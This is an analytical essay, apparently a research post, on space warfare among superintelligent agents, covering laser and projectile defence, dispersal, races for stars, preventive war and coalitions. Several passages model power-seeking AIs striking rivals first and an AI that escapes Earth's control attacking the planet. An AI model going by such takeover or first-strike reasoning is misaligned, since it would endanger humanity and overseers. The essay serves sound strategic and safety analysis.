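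According to the anonymous web page, deflection is not easy, because pushing a million-tonne projectile aside would take about 10²⁰ joules. But launching that projectile at 0.9c takes about 10²⁶ joules, so the attacker would still need a million times more energy than the defender.

Hitting the projectile is harder than pushing it. If it can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration of a falling object on Earth, it could be anywhere in a circle 72,000 km in radius by the time the first laser light arrives. The defender could wait until the projectile is one light-minute away, which shrinks the radius to 20 km, but then the laser hits it with only 3.5 seconds left. Pushing it 100 km aside in that time would take a sideways speed of 28 km per second. A small habitat might need the projectile to miss by only a kilometre, which makes it easier to protect than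 a large structure.

Posting lasers further out avoids this dilemma because they can fire at close range while the projectile is still far from its target. But the defender does not know which direction the attack will come from, so it needs lasers on every side. Posting one station per square light-minute on a sphere one light-day in radius around a star would take about 26 million stations. At a million tonnes each, their total mass would be about twice that of Phobos, the larger moon of Mars, which is very little compared with the mass orbiting most stars.

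The attacker could still send a thousand projectiles past one station. Millidge thinks a galaxy could launch trillions or quintillions of them at once and have each split into smaller ones near its target. The defender's enormous advantage in energy per shot is therefore not the cost ratio β. The guard includes every station and sensor, most of which would never fire in a given attack, while the attacker can send everything to one place. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that adding defences improves the ratio in this situation. Wiblin describes the defender's main advantage as deflection taking far fewer resources than launching. That is fair but incomplete, since nobody has estimated the resources the whole network would need against a concentrated attack.

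### Invasion fleets

A ship sent to capture something has to stop, and stopping from 0.9c takes a great deal of fuel. A rocket with exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light would have to start braking with about 2.5 million times the mass it delivers. If it could turn all its fuel into light, the ratio would be 4.4. Wiblin says slowing down takes roughly as much equipment as speeding up. This greatly understates the attacker's difficulty, because the ship must first accelerate all the fuel it will use to slow down.

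A slower invasion would need less mass. At a tenth of the speed of light, the same rocket would need only 2.7 times the delivered mass, though the journey would take 25 million years. A superintelligence with plans for billions of years might accept that. A ship could also brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail, which creates drag against the thin gas between the stars. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* raises this as an objection, but Millidge had already considered it. He argues that the drag would produce radiation in all directions, while a braking rocket would point its exhaust straight at the defender. Either way, a large fleet would be detectable for thousands of years.

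This argument is weaker for small craft. A one-kilogram probe that slowed from 0.9c over a thousand years would release an average of about 4 megawatts, roughly the output of one large wind turbine, which would be extremely faint from a light year away. One such probe could be all an attacker needs if the probe can copy itself using materials it finds.

In a galaxy that someone else has already settled, though, the probe would have to find matter that nobody was watching. The defenders would have a lot of matter to watch. *Colder Wars*, Gwern's essay on war between star systems, cites an estimate of about 70,000 bodies more than 100 km across in just the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy objects beyond Neptune. But a probe that began to build industry on one of them would give off heat, which might soon reveal it. Until its industry had grown, the probe would face defenders with a whole galaxy's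 factories, and its own reinforcements would be millions of years away.

Millidge expects invaders to succeed only late in a war, after bombardment has opened gaps in the defender's sensor coverage. Their probes would settle in those gaps, recycle the wreckage and eventually build lasers, which could fire with delays of hundreds or thousands of years instead of millions. To prevent this, the holder must watch every useful piece of matter in its galaxy for as long as it has enemies. Millidge calls this relatively easy in peacetime, and much of the equipment would have civilian uses.

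### The cost of dispersal

Most of these defences work best for a holder that gives up its efficient fixed structures, which a commenter on *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* worries are soft targets. Whatever the holder loses by giving them up counts towards the resources it spends on defence.

Millidge acknowledges such a loss. His ideal defender treats anything around a star as expendable. It lifts hydrogen out of its stars, shares it among billions of habitats that generate power by fusion, and moves each habitat at random every few thousand years. It keeps spare factories switched off and cold on obscure orbits. It may still extract energy from the giant black hole at the centre of the galaxy, but it sends the power elsewhere instead of building its computers there. The drawbacks he lists are the propellant used, lower energy efficiency than a Dyson swarm, and slow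 communication.

He considers the last a serious trade-off, because the parts of a powerful mind need to exchange signals quickly. Light crosses a Dyson swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit in about 17 minutes, while a message between habitats a light year apart takes a year. How much this matters depends on what the holder wants. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can make them in a billion separate places and lose very little. An agent that wants to use all its computers at once on one enormous problem could lose most of the value of its resources by dispersing them.

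The energy loss may be smaller than it appears. A star like the Sun fuses only about a tenth of its hydrogen during the main part of its life, while habitats could in principle use nearly all of that hydrogen. Taking the Sun apart would take roughly 20 million years of its output, which is well under a thousandth of the energy its hydrogen could release. But 20 million years is a long time to prepare, and a holder cannot wait until it sees an attack coming, because a laser beam arrives without warning.

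None of the ways to protect a fixed structure looks cheap. Millidge thinks a shield could withstand a long laser strike if it contained several stars' worth of material and had a cooling system many times wider than the Earth's orbit. He also suggests hiding important structures behind a black hole. The objection to this on the anonymous web page is right, because a black hole bends passing light, so a beam wider than the hole converges behind it and can make the places directly behind it brighter.

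Suppose β is 100 and half the holdings would survive a war. The s/β rule then gives a guard of 0.5 per cent of holdings. If dispersal also reduces the holder's output by a fifth, defence takes more than 20 per cent in total, which is too much to count as cheap defence. The one-fifth loss is only an illustration, as there are no published estimates. Dispersal could also make conquest more tempting, because a winner with no other enemies could gather the captured matter into efficient structures again. The matter would then be worth more to the attacker than to the holder.

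A holder could instead keep its Dyson swarms running and accept that it might lose them. An attacker who wants resources gains nothing by melting a swarm unless it can then take the star. The holder may therefore need to disperse only its weapons, sensors and enough industry to rebuild. In every century without an attack, the swarms would produce more than it took to build them. This defence against capture takes fewer resources, but it leaves most of the holder's wealth open to destruction by anyone who hates the holder or wants to extort something from it.

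Moving faster also leaves travellers less time to respond to changes at their destination. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* considers a vessel so fast that time on board passes about 10,000 times more slowly than on Earth. If it were heading towards Earth, its crew would watch all 10,000 years of human civilisation go by in less than a year, and in that time a harmless species could become a dangerous one.

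### War at shorter distances

Andromeda is a nearby galaxy, and Millidge expects attacks to be even less practical between groups of galaxies tens of millions of light years apart. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg told Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours that defence looks strongest on the largest scales, because the expansion of the universe eventually carries regions so far apart that not even light can travel between them.

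The defender's advantage shrinks at shorter distances. Millidge argues that it is only small within a single galaxy because lasers are more accurate when the information used to aim them is only years or centuries old, and because projectiles give less warning and are harder to detect against the activity inside a galaxy. The table shows how quickly the numbers change with distance. In the last column, the attacker directs the full output of one Sun-like star at a single habitat, and the habitat changes its velocity enough that a beam wide enough to cover every place it might be would be no stronger than sunlight on Earth.

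| Distance | Age of information when a laser hits | Warning of a projectile at 0.9c, seen at launch | Aperture for a spot 300 km in radius | Velocity change needed to dodge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next galaxy (2.5 million light years) | 5 million years | 278,000 years | 96 million km | 2 millimetres a second |
| Far side of the galaxy (50,000 light years) | 100,000 years | 5,600 years | 1.9 million km | 10 centimetres a second |
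| Neighbouring star (5 light years) | 10 years | 7 months | 190 km | 950 metres a second |
| Same planetary system (five times the Earth–Sun distance) | 83 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 3 metres | 60,000 km a second |

A habitat threatened from a neighbouring star would have to change its velocity about once every ten years. With exhaust at 10,000 km a second, it would use up about 60 per cent of its mass in 100,000 years. It might save propellant by using sails or by exchanging momentum with other habitats, and the attacker cannot aim a star's whole output at billions of habitats at once. Even so, the resources needed for dodging are no longer negligible. Inside a planetary system, dodging is impossible because the habitat would have to move at a fifth of the speed of light.

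This is a problem for the claim about first grabbers in the galaxy with five holders. A rival might control a star only 5 light years from one of the large holder's. The large holder could then be fairly safe deep inside its territory and still need a lot of resources to defend its border. The shape of its holdings would matter as well as their size, because fewer of its stars would be near a rival if they formed one solid block than if they were scattered among its rivals' stars.

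Sandberg does not think safety increases steadily with distance. In Earth orbit, lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous because everything is close together and moving fast. People on Mars are safer from attack by Earth because they have months to move out of a missile's way. War might become easier again between neighbouring star systems, if better technology put them within easy reach, and then harder across a whole galaxy because of the delays. He concludes that war "looks unlikely on some size scales but not on others".

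His case for defence seems to depend on seeing weapons in time to avoid them, which would be impossible if they travelled at or near the speed of light. He has a good answer for lasers, which is that a spacecraft moving at random does not have to see the beam, because the attacker cannot know where to aim. He calculated that lasers on a Dyson sphere could boil away planets many light years off but would still miss a ship that kept changing course.

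The objection is stronger if the projectile can steer. Sandberg says a habitat 100 metres from its expected position might escape an asteroid completely, but that is true only if the asteroid cannot correct its course. A projectile travelling at 0.999c and first seen one light-hour away arrives 3.6 seconds after the light that reveals it. But time on board runs slowly, so by its own clock it has less than three minutes of that last light-hour to find the habitat and turn, and every grain of dust in its path hits it like a bomb. Sandberg also says that a missile aimed using inside information could be a real danger, and that he has not worked out what the ultimate missile would be.

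Contrary to Millidge, *Colder Wars* argues that war between star systems favours whoever strikes first. An attacker can come from any direction and hurl an asteroid or comet at a planet whose position is predictable for centuries. Blowing it up does not help, because the same mass continues towards the planet at the same speed. The asteroid can also carry lasers to shoot at the defences, and the attack can succeed even if these lasers lose every exchange, as long as they last until impact.

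Energy would not be an obstacle to using a comet as a weapon. Accelerating Halley's comet to half the speed of light would take two or three hours of the Sun's total output. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to the same speed would take about 25,000 years of that output, so the essay's most extreme weapon, a moon, is less realistic.

But the essay underestimates how much early warning helps. If the defender first sees the comet a light year away, changing its sideways speed by 0.3 metres a second is enough to make it miss the Earth. Light pressure could do this with about a hundred-millionth of the energy used to launch the comet. Finding the comet and overcoming its thrusters and lasers might still be difficult. *Colder Wars* admits it is unclear who would win this fight and then assumes the attacker does. Its conclusion is also mainly about planets, and Millidge and Sandberg agree that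 planets are easy targets.

Between neighbouring stars, a holder may have to rely on retaliation to make up for weaker defences. Korhonen argues that an attacker could not be confident of destroying everything that might strike back. Since weapons would take decades or centuries to arrive, the victim would not need forces on constant alert, so the risk of accidents would be lower than with nuclear missiles on Earth. *Colder Wars* points out that the victim also has to know whom to attack. An enemy could strike with a comet from the victim's own system or one stolen from a third party. This could hide the attacker's identity if the victim had four rivals nearby, though probably not if it had only one.

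### Assumptions that could reverse the result

Millidge assumes that there are no wormholes and that nothing travels faster than light. If he is wrong, an attacker could aim using up-to-date information, or send reinforcements to a beachhead in another galaxy without waiting millions of years. Defenders could use the same technology to see attacks sooner and reinforce threatened systems, so it might not favour attackers overall. But distance would no longer be a reason to expect defence to be cheap.

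Millidge also assumes that the two sides are equal. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* says this makes his argument circular. That is unfair, since attackers could have the advantage in a war between equals. The assumption does limit what his result applies to, although greater wealth alone may not change the result much between galaxies. The velocity change a habitat needs rises only with the square root of the attacker's laser power. If the attacker had a thousand times the 10³⁵ watts in his example, the habitat would have to change its velocity by about 970 metres a second every 5 million years instead of 31, which it could still keep up for a very long time. A large gap in technology would be more serious, because an attacker whose projectiles the defender could not detect would escape nearly all of the defences he describes.

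The defender must also have prepared, since a holder with all its industry in Dyson swarms could lose it in a single strike. Millidge's defender acts as one agent, with error correction to stop its parts from drifting apart, which is harder when those parts are dispersed. Korhonen expects distant colonies to make their own decisions about war if travel and communication between stars remain difficult. If a holder's habitats split into hostile factions, they would fight at the distances where defence has the least advantage.

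Dropping the assumption that nobody wins by sabotage or cyberattack is the change most likely to reverse the result. Millidge leaves both out of his analysis, but expects cyber defence to win in the long run because the mathematics of cryptography strongly favours defenders. That is a good reason to think a holder could keep its messages secret and reject forged orders, but a weaker reason to think its software would contain no exploitable mistakes or that no part of its civilisation could be persuaded to change sides.

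Sandberg worries more about such attacks than about explosions. He suggests that the more an attacker knows about its target, the less energy it needs. An attacker that knows only roughly where the target is has to destroy the whole area, while one that knows what the target thinks may be able to win it over with a letter. He thinks computer viruses and very persuasive ideas might be the most dangerous weapons in future wars.

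A successful attack of this kind would avoid almost everything that makes conquest across space difficult. A message travels at the speed of light, needs very little energy and does not have to slow down at its destination. It could also take over the holder's machines intact, leaving nearly all the holdings for the attacker. Spreading out would give little protection if billions of habitats ran the same software, because a single flaw could expose them all.

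## The period before defences are in place

When a superintelligence first takes resources, its industry is in one or two places, its rivals can watch it build, and they are too close for distance to protect it much. It doesn't yet have the habitats spread across a galaxy, sensors facing every direction and well-tested software that might make a mature civilisation very hard to rob. The argument about mature civilisations therefore doesn't show whether it would survive long enough to become one.

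### From Earth to other stars

Expansion would probably start on Earth, continue around the Sun and then move on to other stars. One agent could win outright at any of these stages.

On Earth, every rival is within range of every other. A missile can cross an ocean in about half an hour, and a cyberattack can reach the other side of the world in a fraction of a second. Holders cannot keep their computers, power stations and factories out of reach, so their safety depends on secrecy, the threat of retaliation or being much more capable than their rivals.

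In the solar system, a small lead can become decisive because machines that build more machines grow in number exponentially. Suppose an agent has an industrial base of a billion kilograms in space and wants to convert a mass equal to Mercury's into solar collectors. The base must double about 48 times. If it doubles every year, this takes 48 years, and a rival that starts a year late will always be half as large. If it doubles every month, this takes four years, and a rival that starts a year late will be about 1/4,000 as large.

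Exponential growth also leaves rivals little time to react, since half the collectors appear in the last doubling. A rival that notices the project when it is 1 per cent complete has fewer than seven doublings left, or about seven months if the base doubles every month. The early stages might look like ordinary asteroid mining, but collectors that caught 1 per cent of the Sun's light would give off about 30 million times as much heat as the Earth does, and everyone in the solar system would notice.

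The first swarm would be vulnerable even if nobody fired at it, because a rival could shade it by putting its own collectors closer to the Sun. Each side would then have a reason to move inwards until its equipment could no longer get rid of the heat.

Distances between stars are much longer, but a newcomer to another star system starts again from almost nothing. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considers settlement probes with payloads ranging from 500 tonnes down to less than a millionth of a gram. He cites an earlier estimate that putting a new system's resources to use would take about 40 years. For much of that time, the newcomer would have only a small factory's defences to protect a whole star system.

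### An early war between Earth and space

It is unclear whether a superintelligence based on Earth would beat one that had moved into space. The argument for the one in space is that nearly all the solar system's matter and energy is there. An agent that escaped Earth's control could build a laser with a beam wider than the planet, or steer a large asteroid into it. Earth might not recover from a single successful attack. On this view, anyone who wants to be safe on Earth must control enough of the solar system to defeat whatever a rival could build from the rest.

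Earth may have the advantage because large structures in space are fragile. A wide, thin mirror takes far more resources to build than a projectile that could wreck it. Earth also starts with nearly all the factories. The agent in space could respond by building further away, but it would then have even less help from Earth.

Both views could be right, but at different times. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. Suppose the agent in space starts with a thousandth of that, and both it and Earth double their energy use every year. After nine years, Earth's industry would give off enough heat to warm the planet by 5 or 6 degrees Celsius, even before any feedback effects. If Earth stopped growing there, the agent in space would need about ten more years to catch up. Earth would therefore have nearly two decades to win, if it noticed the threat and was willing to attack something that might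 still look like a mining company. After that, Earth's position would quickly become hopeless, since even a thousandth of the Sun's output is about 20 billion times what humanity uses now.

Near-Earth space today offers some evidence about the early part of such a contest. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that offence has built-in advantages there. On Earth, a defender can hide, fortify its position and fight close to its supplies, while an attacker usually loses strength as it advances. In orbit, the defender's equipment is visible to everyone and far from any base, and the attacker loses strength more slowly. Kleitz concludes that a state defends itself in space mainly by counterattacking at once. This gives both sides more reason to strike first, though he thinks deterrence and arms control could still prevent war.

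This seems to contradict Millidge, who thinks remoteness helps the defender. But a satellite is far from its own side's factories, while a mature civilisation in another galaxy has factories nearby and is far only from the attacker. Distance starts to favour a holder once it can make replacements and weapons locally. Until then, its position is more like a satellite operator's.

### Racing for unclaimed stars

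Suppose two groups leave the same solar system at the same time, and each wants as much of the universe as it can get. Sandberg finds that if each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources takes everything. It sends probes of the same mass as the other group's to the same places, and uses its extra resources to make them faster.

If a group turns a fraction f of its matter into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, the probes travel at

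v = c√(1 − f²)

Suppose one group has 60 units of matter, the other has 40, and each builds 20 units of probes. The richer group's probes travel at 0.943c and the poorer group's at 0.866c.

| Distance to target | Richer group arrives after | Poorer group arrives after | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 light years | 5.3 years | 5.8 years | 6 months |
| 100 light years | 106 years | 115 years | 9 years |
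| 1,000 light years | 1,061 years | 1,155 years | 94 years |
| 50,000 light years | 53,000 years | 57,700 years | 4,700 years |

Sandberg assumes that nobody can take claimed resources, because a holder who can convert matter into energy could destroy them rather than surrender them, so an invader would gain nothing. A probe that has just landed cannot make that threat, because it has not yet built the equipment. If a newcomer needs 40 years to develop a system, the richer group in this example has a long enough lead only at targets more than about 425 light years away. At closer targets, the second probe arrives while the first is still building. The second probe could also attack without slowing down, as a relativistic projectile.

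The result also depends on how much each group knows about the other's plans. A poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to the best targets, but it would need to do so secretly, because a richer group that knew could do the same and still win. Dust and radiation also limit speed, since they would destroy a probe that went too fast. Once both sides reach that limit, extra resources no longer make probes arrive earlier. A group might then launch probes that will probably fail, hoping that one gets through and the competitor's does not.

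Launching first is often a mistake. On a journey of a billion light years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it yields technology that makes a probe faster by just a billionth of the speed of light. Sandberg suggests that rational competitors might therefore all wait until their technology can't improve any further. But if they all waited, the richer group would be certain to win, so the poorer one has a reason to leave early and in secret.

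A group can also overcome a large disadvantage by expanding nearby first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources sends probes straight to a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival would need 361 years by the same route, but can arrive after 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby systems. To win, it must gather for at least 7 years but less than 40. The richer group could have kept its lead by doing the same, so Sandberg calls its choice a major strategic mistake. The example also shows why nearby stars would be worth fighting over, although the first group to arrive has the shortest lead there.

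### Building an attack and building a defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of how long a newcomer is exposed. Their draft paper asks whether the future will belong to one superintelligence or several, which they call the polarity problem. It considers two power-seeking AIs, one of which starts developing before the other, and uses three lengths of time:

- attack time, which an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival
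- defence time, which an AI needs to build a defence that stops all such attacks
- lag, which is how far the second AI is behind the first

The leader wins if its attack time is shorter than the lag plus the defence time. How long each AI takes to become capable of attacking or defending makes no difference, because it delays both equally.

In the paper's first case, the lag averages 60 days (the paper does not specify a unit), an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. The leader strikes on day 6, counting from when it is able to begin, while the second AI would not be defended until day 63. Even allowing for some uncertainty in each number, the leader is almost certain to win. In the other case, the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence still takes 3. The second AI is safe on day 18, and the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3 per cent.

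Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that the first case is closer to the truth. As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, attackers have the advantage when investment is low, and one AI could be months ahead if progress comes in jumps. They expect the leader to attack unless a failed attack would do it great harm. Several AIs are more likely to survive if there are many of them and none knows whether it is ahead. An attacker would have to beat every rival in time, and each AI would have more reason to build its own defence first.

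In the model, a first grabber is also in danger from those behind it. The second AI can disable the first grabber if its lag plus its attack time is shorter than the first grabber's defence time. Suppose a first grabber needs 40 years to secure a new star system, and a rival 5 years behind needs 20 years to prepare an attack and send it there. The attack arrives 25 years after the first grabber started, before its defences are ready, and succeeds. An attack from another galaxy could not arrive in time.

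In the model, a defence stops no attacks until it is finished, and then stops every attack for ever. In reality, a half-built defence would probably stop some attacks, which would shorten the dangerous period. But a holder that keeps taking new systems will always have some undefended, even when its oldest are secure.

### Attacking while it is still possible

Rivals who expect to be shut out permanently have a reason to fight even if they would otherwise prefer peace. A preventive attack is one made now because the target will be harder to attack later.

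Suppose a first grabber holds resources worth 60 units to whoever controls them, and war would not damage them. Its rivals, if they can agree to act together, have an even chance of taking everything now at a cost of 10 units. Their expected gain is

0.5 × 60 − 10 = 20

If they wait, the holder improves its defences and their chance of winning falls.

| Rivals' chance of winning later | Expected gain from attacking later | Lost by waiting |
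|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.1 | −4, so they would not attack | 20 |

The fewer resources defence will require later, the stronger the rivals' reason to attack now, up to the point where they would lose their entire expected gain by waiting. This is a problem for the view that the first agents to seize resources will keep them. If rivals believe that mature holders are unbeatable, they have more reason to attack young ones, and an agent that announced that its defences would soon be perfect would give its rivals a reason to attack sooner.

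War would still be wasteful. The holder has an even chance of keeping its 60 units, so it would keep at most 30 on average, even if fighting uses up none of its resources. It would do better to give the rivals 20 and keep 40.

But it cannot just promise to compensate them later. Once its defences are ready, the rivals would lose 4 units on average by attacking, so they could not punish it for breaking the promise. They can foresee this, so they have no reason to trust the promise now. In 1995, James Fearon identified this problem as a cause of war between rational states, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that several other causes of war have the same basic structure. In each case, because power is shifting greatly and quickly, the side about to become stronger cannot commit to giving up enough to keep the peace.

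Powell's condition is that war follows when power shifts by more than the amount that peace would save. In his version of Fearon's model, one state's chance of winning a war is about to rise by Δ, and war would destroy a fraction D of what they are fighting over. If both states are very patient, the declining state attacks when

Δ(1 − D) > D

If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, any shift larger than 25 percentage points leads to war. If a first grabber's chance of surviving an attack were about to rise from 50 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, it would be at risk of attack unless war would destroy more than a third of the resources.

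The risk of war depends on how much power shifts between one round of bargaining and the next. If the holder's defences improved gradually, it could make new offers as they did, and no single shift might be large enough to cause war. This is harder between stars, because if an offer and its answer take ten years to travel back and forth, each round includes ten years of building.

Handing over 20 units of resources immediately is more credible than promising to share later. In Powell's model, a state that gives up territory while it is weak may be able to demand it back once it is strong. Cheap defence makes the holder's promises worthless, but it also makes this kind of reversal much less likely, because the recipients can build defences too. Even before they do, the holder would expect to gain nothing by trying to take the 20 units back if it faced the same odds and losses as its rivals,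 since a 50% chance of winning 20 units is worth 10 and the attack would use up 10.

A gift of 20 units deters the rivals only if they would lose it after a failed attack. They can then keep 20 for certain or fight for all 60, which is also worth 20 on average. If they could keep the gift even after a failed attack, they would have an even chance of winning the other 40. Attacking would use up 10, so they would still gain 10 on average. The holder would have to give them 40 units to remove that gain. For 20 to be enough, the holder therefore needs either a means of retaliation or a way to delay the transfer until just before its defences are ready.

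Resources that also provide military strength are harder to give away. Powell discusses Fearon's result that two states can avoid war over such territory if each small concession shifts power only slightly. If one concession shifts power suddenly, as giving up a mountain pass might, very patient states can end up fighting. A holder could perhaps give away a thousand distant stars safely, but giving away the only base from which its rivals could reach its main factories might cause the war it was trying to prevent.

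The holder could also avoid the problem by taking less in the first place. With the same odds and costs, a holding of 20 units is not worth attacking. But the holder may not know how much war would cost its rivals, and *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that a state in this position will often accept some risk of war. Grabbing more raises that risk but leaves the state with more if the other side gives in.

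Suppose 60 units are available. War would cause the grabber losses worth 5 units and its rivals losses worth either 10 or 20, with equal probability. The grabber could take 20 units without risking war. If it takes 40, there is an even chance of war, but it ends up with 27.5 on average. Taking all 60 makes war certain and leaves it with 25. A rational grabber that cared only about its average result would take 40.

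Asking the rivals how much they would lose by fighting would not help, because they would gain by exaggerating their willingness to fight. A holder also cannot always prove how strong it is. In Fearon's example, the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake without revealing plans that depended on secrecy. A first grabber that wrongly thought its rivals had a 10 per cent chance of winning would see no reason to offer them anything.

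This danger could begin before anyone leaves Earth. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It claims that both private information and the inability to make binding commitments create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that bargaining would save the weaker side, because the leader can accept whatever the weaker AI gives it and attack anyway. Their objection is strongest when the leader can win quickly and lose little in the fight. It applies less well when a first grabber offers concessions to rivals who could attack it now, since the grabber needs them to stay peaceful only until its defences are ready.

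### The cost of arriving first

The contest function used earlier for attack and defence also gives a rough estimate of how much the race Carlsmith describes could waste. If each racer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, two equal racers will each spend a quarter of the prize's value, or half in total. Five equal racers will spend 80 per cent in total. If the winner expected to keep only half of what it took, the prize would be worth half as much and the racers would spend half as much. Secure possession may therefore save resources that later wars would have consumed, but the race can use up some or all of that saving.

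In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson examines an extreme version of this race. He supposes that colonists send small craft, called seeds, to unclaimed star systems, and that the first seed to land keeps the system. Colonists differ in what they want and how they travel, and over many generations those who travel fastest come to dominate the frontier. Those who spend resources on anything other than travelling fast find the next systems already taken.

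Suppose a colony can launch N seeds, and on average one in every A survives the journey. Each colony then founds an average of N/A new colonies. If N/A were greater than one at the frontier, colonists could travel a little faster, lose more seeds and still have enough survivors to pull ahead. They would keep doing so until N/A fell to one. A colony that could launch a million seeds would end up sending all of them on journeys so fast or so long that only one was likely to arrive.

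In two versions of Hanson's model, colonists do best to wait until their local economy's growth slows before leaving home, because they can then send out many more seeds.

There are two reasons to think the waste would be less extreme. The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel, so selection for speed cannot continue for ever. Machines can also check copies of their goals for errors, so they would be unlikely to gradually become agents that care only about speed.

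An agent with other goals could expand as fast as one that valued only expansion, then pursue those goals once there was nothing left to claim. The instructions for doing so would add very little to a probe's mass. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would arrive about four days late after a journey of 10 billion light years. The winners therefore need not be the agents with the least interest in anything besides expansion, although this strategy requires a lot of patience and the race would still use just as many resources.

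Sandberg is also more optimistic about the total resources the race would use. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can usefully go, and the resources needed to reach that limit are tiny compared with what the probes could claim. He expects serious waste mainly when competitors at the speed limit keep launching extra probes to improve their odds, or when a journey is so dangerous that they must send huge numbers. Hanson's model better describes a long race with many generations of colonists and no speed limit that everyone can reach, while Sandberg's fits a short race between a few mature agents, which is closer to what most writers on superintelligence have in mind.

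Even a race that used relatively few resources could do damage by leaving less time to build defences and negotiate. A holder that puts everything into its next launch leaves its existing systems exposed, but if it stops to fortify them, it may lose the next ones. An agreement to go slower would also be hard to enforce. Hanson pointed out in a 1998 mailing-list message that the resources needed to catch someone who slips ahead rise roughly exponentially with the size of their lead.

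## What a coalition adds to an attack

Millidge's analysis leaves out coalitions, which are groups of rivals that pool resources to attack one holder. In the galaxy with five holders, the four small ones could form a coalition against the large one.

Rivals may lack the force to win an attack, or winning may use up more resources than it captures. Pooling force lets rivals win more attacks. It does not by itself make any attack profitable, because four rivals who share the resources spent on a war must also share what they capture, and neither total changes.

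### How much more guard a holder needs

Suppose the larger effective force always wins, and each unit of guard counts as β units of attacking force. To beat d units of guard, attackers must commit slightly more than βd units of force. They will attack only if both their budget and the value of the prize exceed βd, so the holder is safe once βd reaches the smaller of the two.

Suppose the large holder has 60 units and its four rivals have 10 each. Half of the large holder's units would survive a war, so the prize is 30. One rival can spend only 10, so the holder needs a βd of 10. Together, the four rivals can spend 40 but would gain only 30, so the holder needs a βd of 30.

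| Cost ratio β | Guard needed against one rival | Guard needed against all four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% of holdings | 50% of holdings |
| 10 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.17% | 0.5% |

The coalition has four times the force of one rival, but it only triples the guard the defender needs. Three rivals can already commit resources worth as much as the prize, so any further rivals add force that the coalition has no reason to use.

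A small holder has less reason to worry about coalitions. If it has 10 units, the prize for attacking it is only 5, and each of its rivals has enough resources to fight for that alone. It therefore needs a βd of 5 whether or not they work together.

Pooling therefore matters when each rival has some force but not enough alone. Konrad and Kovenock (2008) reach a similar conclusion in *The Alliance Formation Puzzle and Capacity Constraints*. Allies tend to leave the work to one another and may quarrel afterwards, but an alliance can still be worthwhile when their budget limits are intermediate.

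Peace can last a long time even when a holder's guard is too weak to deter a coalition. Suppose β is 10 and the large holder keeps a guard of 1.5 units, so that βd is 15. No rival can attack alone, and the galaxy might stay quiet for a million years. But any two rivals could spend 15 of their 20 units and capture 30. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) calls a network of alliances "war-stable" only if no two countries can make a third vulnerable by becoming allies, and no country would gain by dropping an ally. The galaxy fails this test because two rivals could ally and defeat the large holder. With a guard of 2.5 units it would pass, because no pair could win, but three rivals together still could. A holder that wants stable holdings therefore has to consider larger groups as well as pairs.

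These figures hold only if the stronger side always wins, as it does in Tullock's contest function when the exponent m is very large. A coalition makes less difference when m is smaller. In the table, β is 10.

| Exponent m | Guard needed against one rival | Guard needed against all four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Very large | 1.7% | 5% |

With m = 1, a small attack has as good a chance of success per unit used as a large one, so a single rival with 10 units is as hard to deter as a coalition with 40. Coalitions matter most when small attacks have almost no chance of success.

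### Allies that make one another more effective

So far the coalition's force has been the sum of its members' forces. If allies fight better together than apart, they need less force to match each unit of guard, which lowers β and makes attacks more profitable as well as more feasible.

Position is the most likely source of such a gain. Much of the defender's advantage comes from distance, and a coalition may include a member near the holder. Instead of sending fleets across the galaxy, distant members could beam energy to this neighbour, which would build the weapons and launch them from a few light years away. If this halved β from 10 to 5, the large holder would need a guard of 10 per cent of its holdings instead of 5 per cent.

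A coalition can also attack from several sides. That does little against a holder whose sensors and lasers already face every direction, but it weakens defences that depend on knowing where the enemy is, such as dust clouds along likely routes. Allies at different distances would have to launch at different times to arrive together. They could agree on a schedule thousands of years ahead, but if some arrived late, the holder could repair its defences between attacks.

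### Benefits that allies do not have to divide

Allies have to divide the stars they capture, because only one of them can have each star. But if they remove a holder that threatened them all, each ally is safer, and a larger coalition does not reduce the safety each member gains.

If each of the four rivals values the large holder's removal at 5 units, the total prize rises from 30 to 50, and the coalition's budget of 40 now limits the attack. At β = 10, the holder needs a guard of 6.7 per cent of its holdings.

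The difference grows with the number of rivals. In the next table, β is still 10 and the large holder still has 60 units, but there are more rivals with 10 units each.

| Number of rivals | Pooled budget | Guard if they gain only resources | Guard if each also gains 5 from the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 40 | 5% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 80 | 5% | 12% |
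| 20 | 200 | 5% | 22% |

With 20 rivals, defence takes many more resources, though each rival is as weak as before. A superintelligence that grabs resources first and has many small neighbours should therefore care a great deal whether they consider it dangerous.

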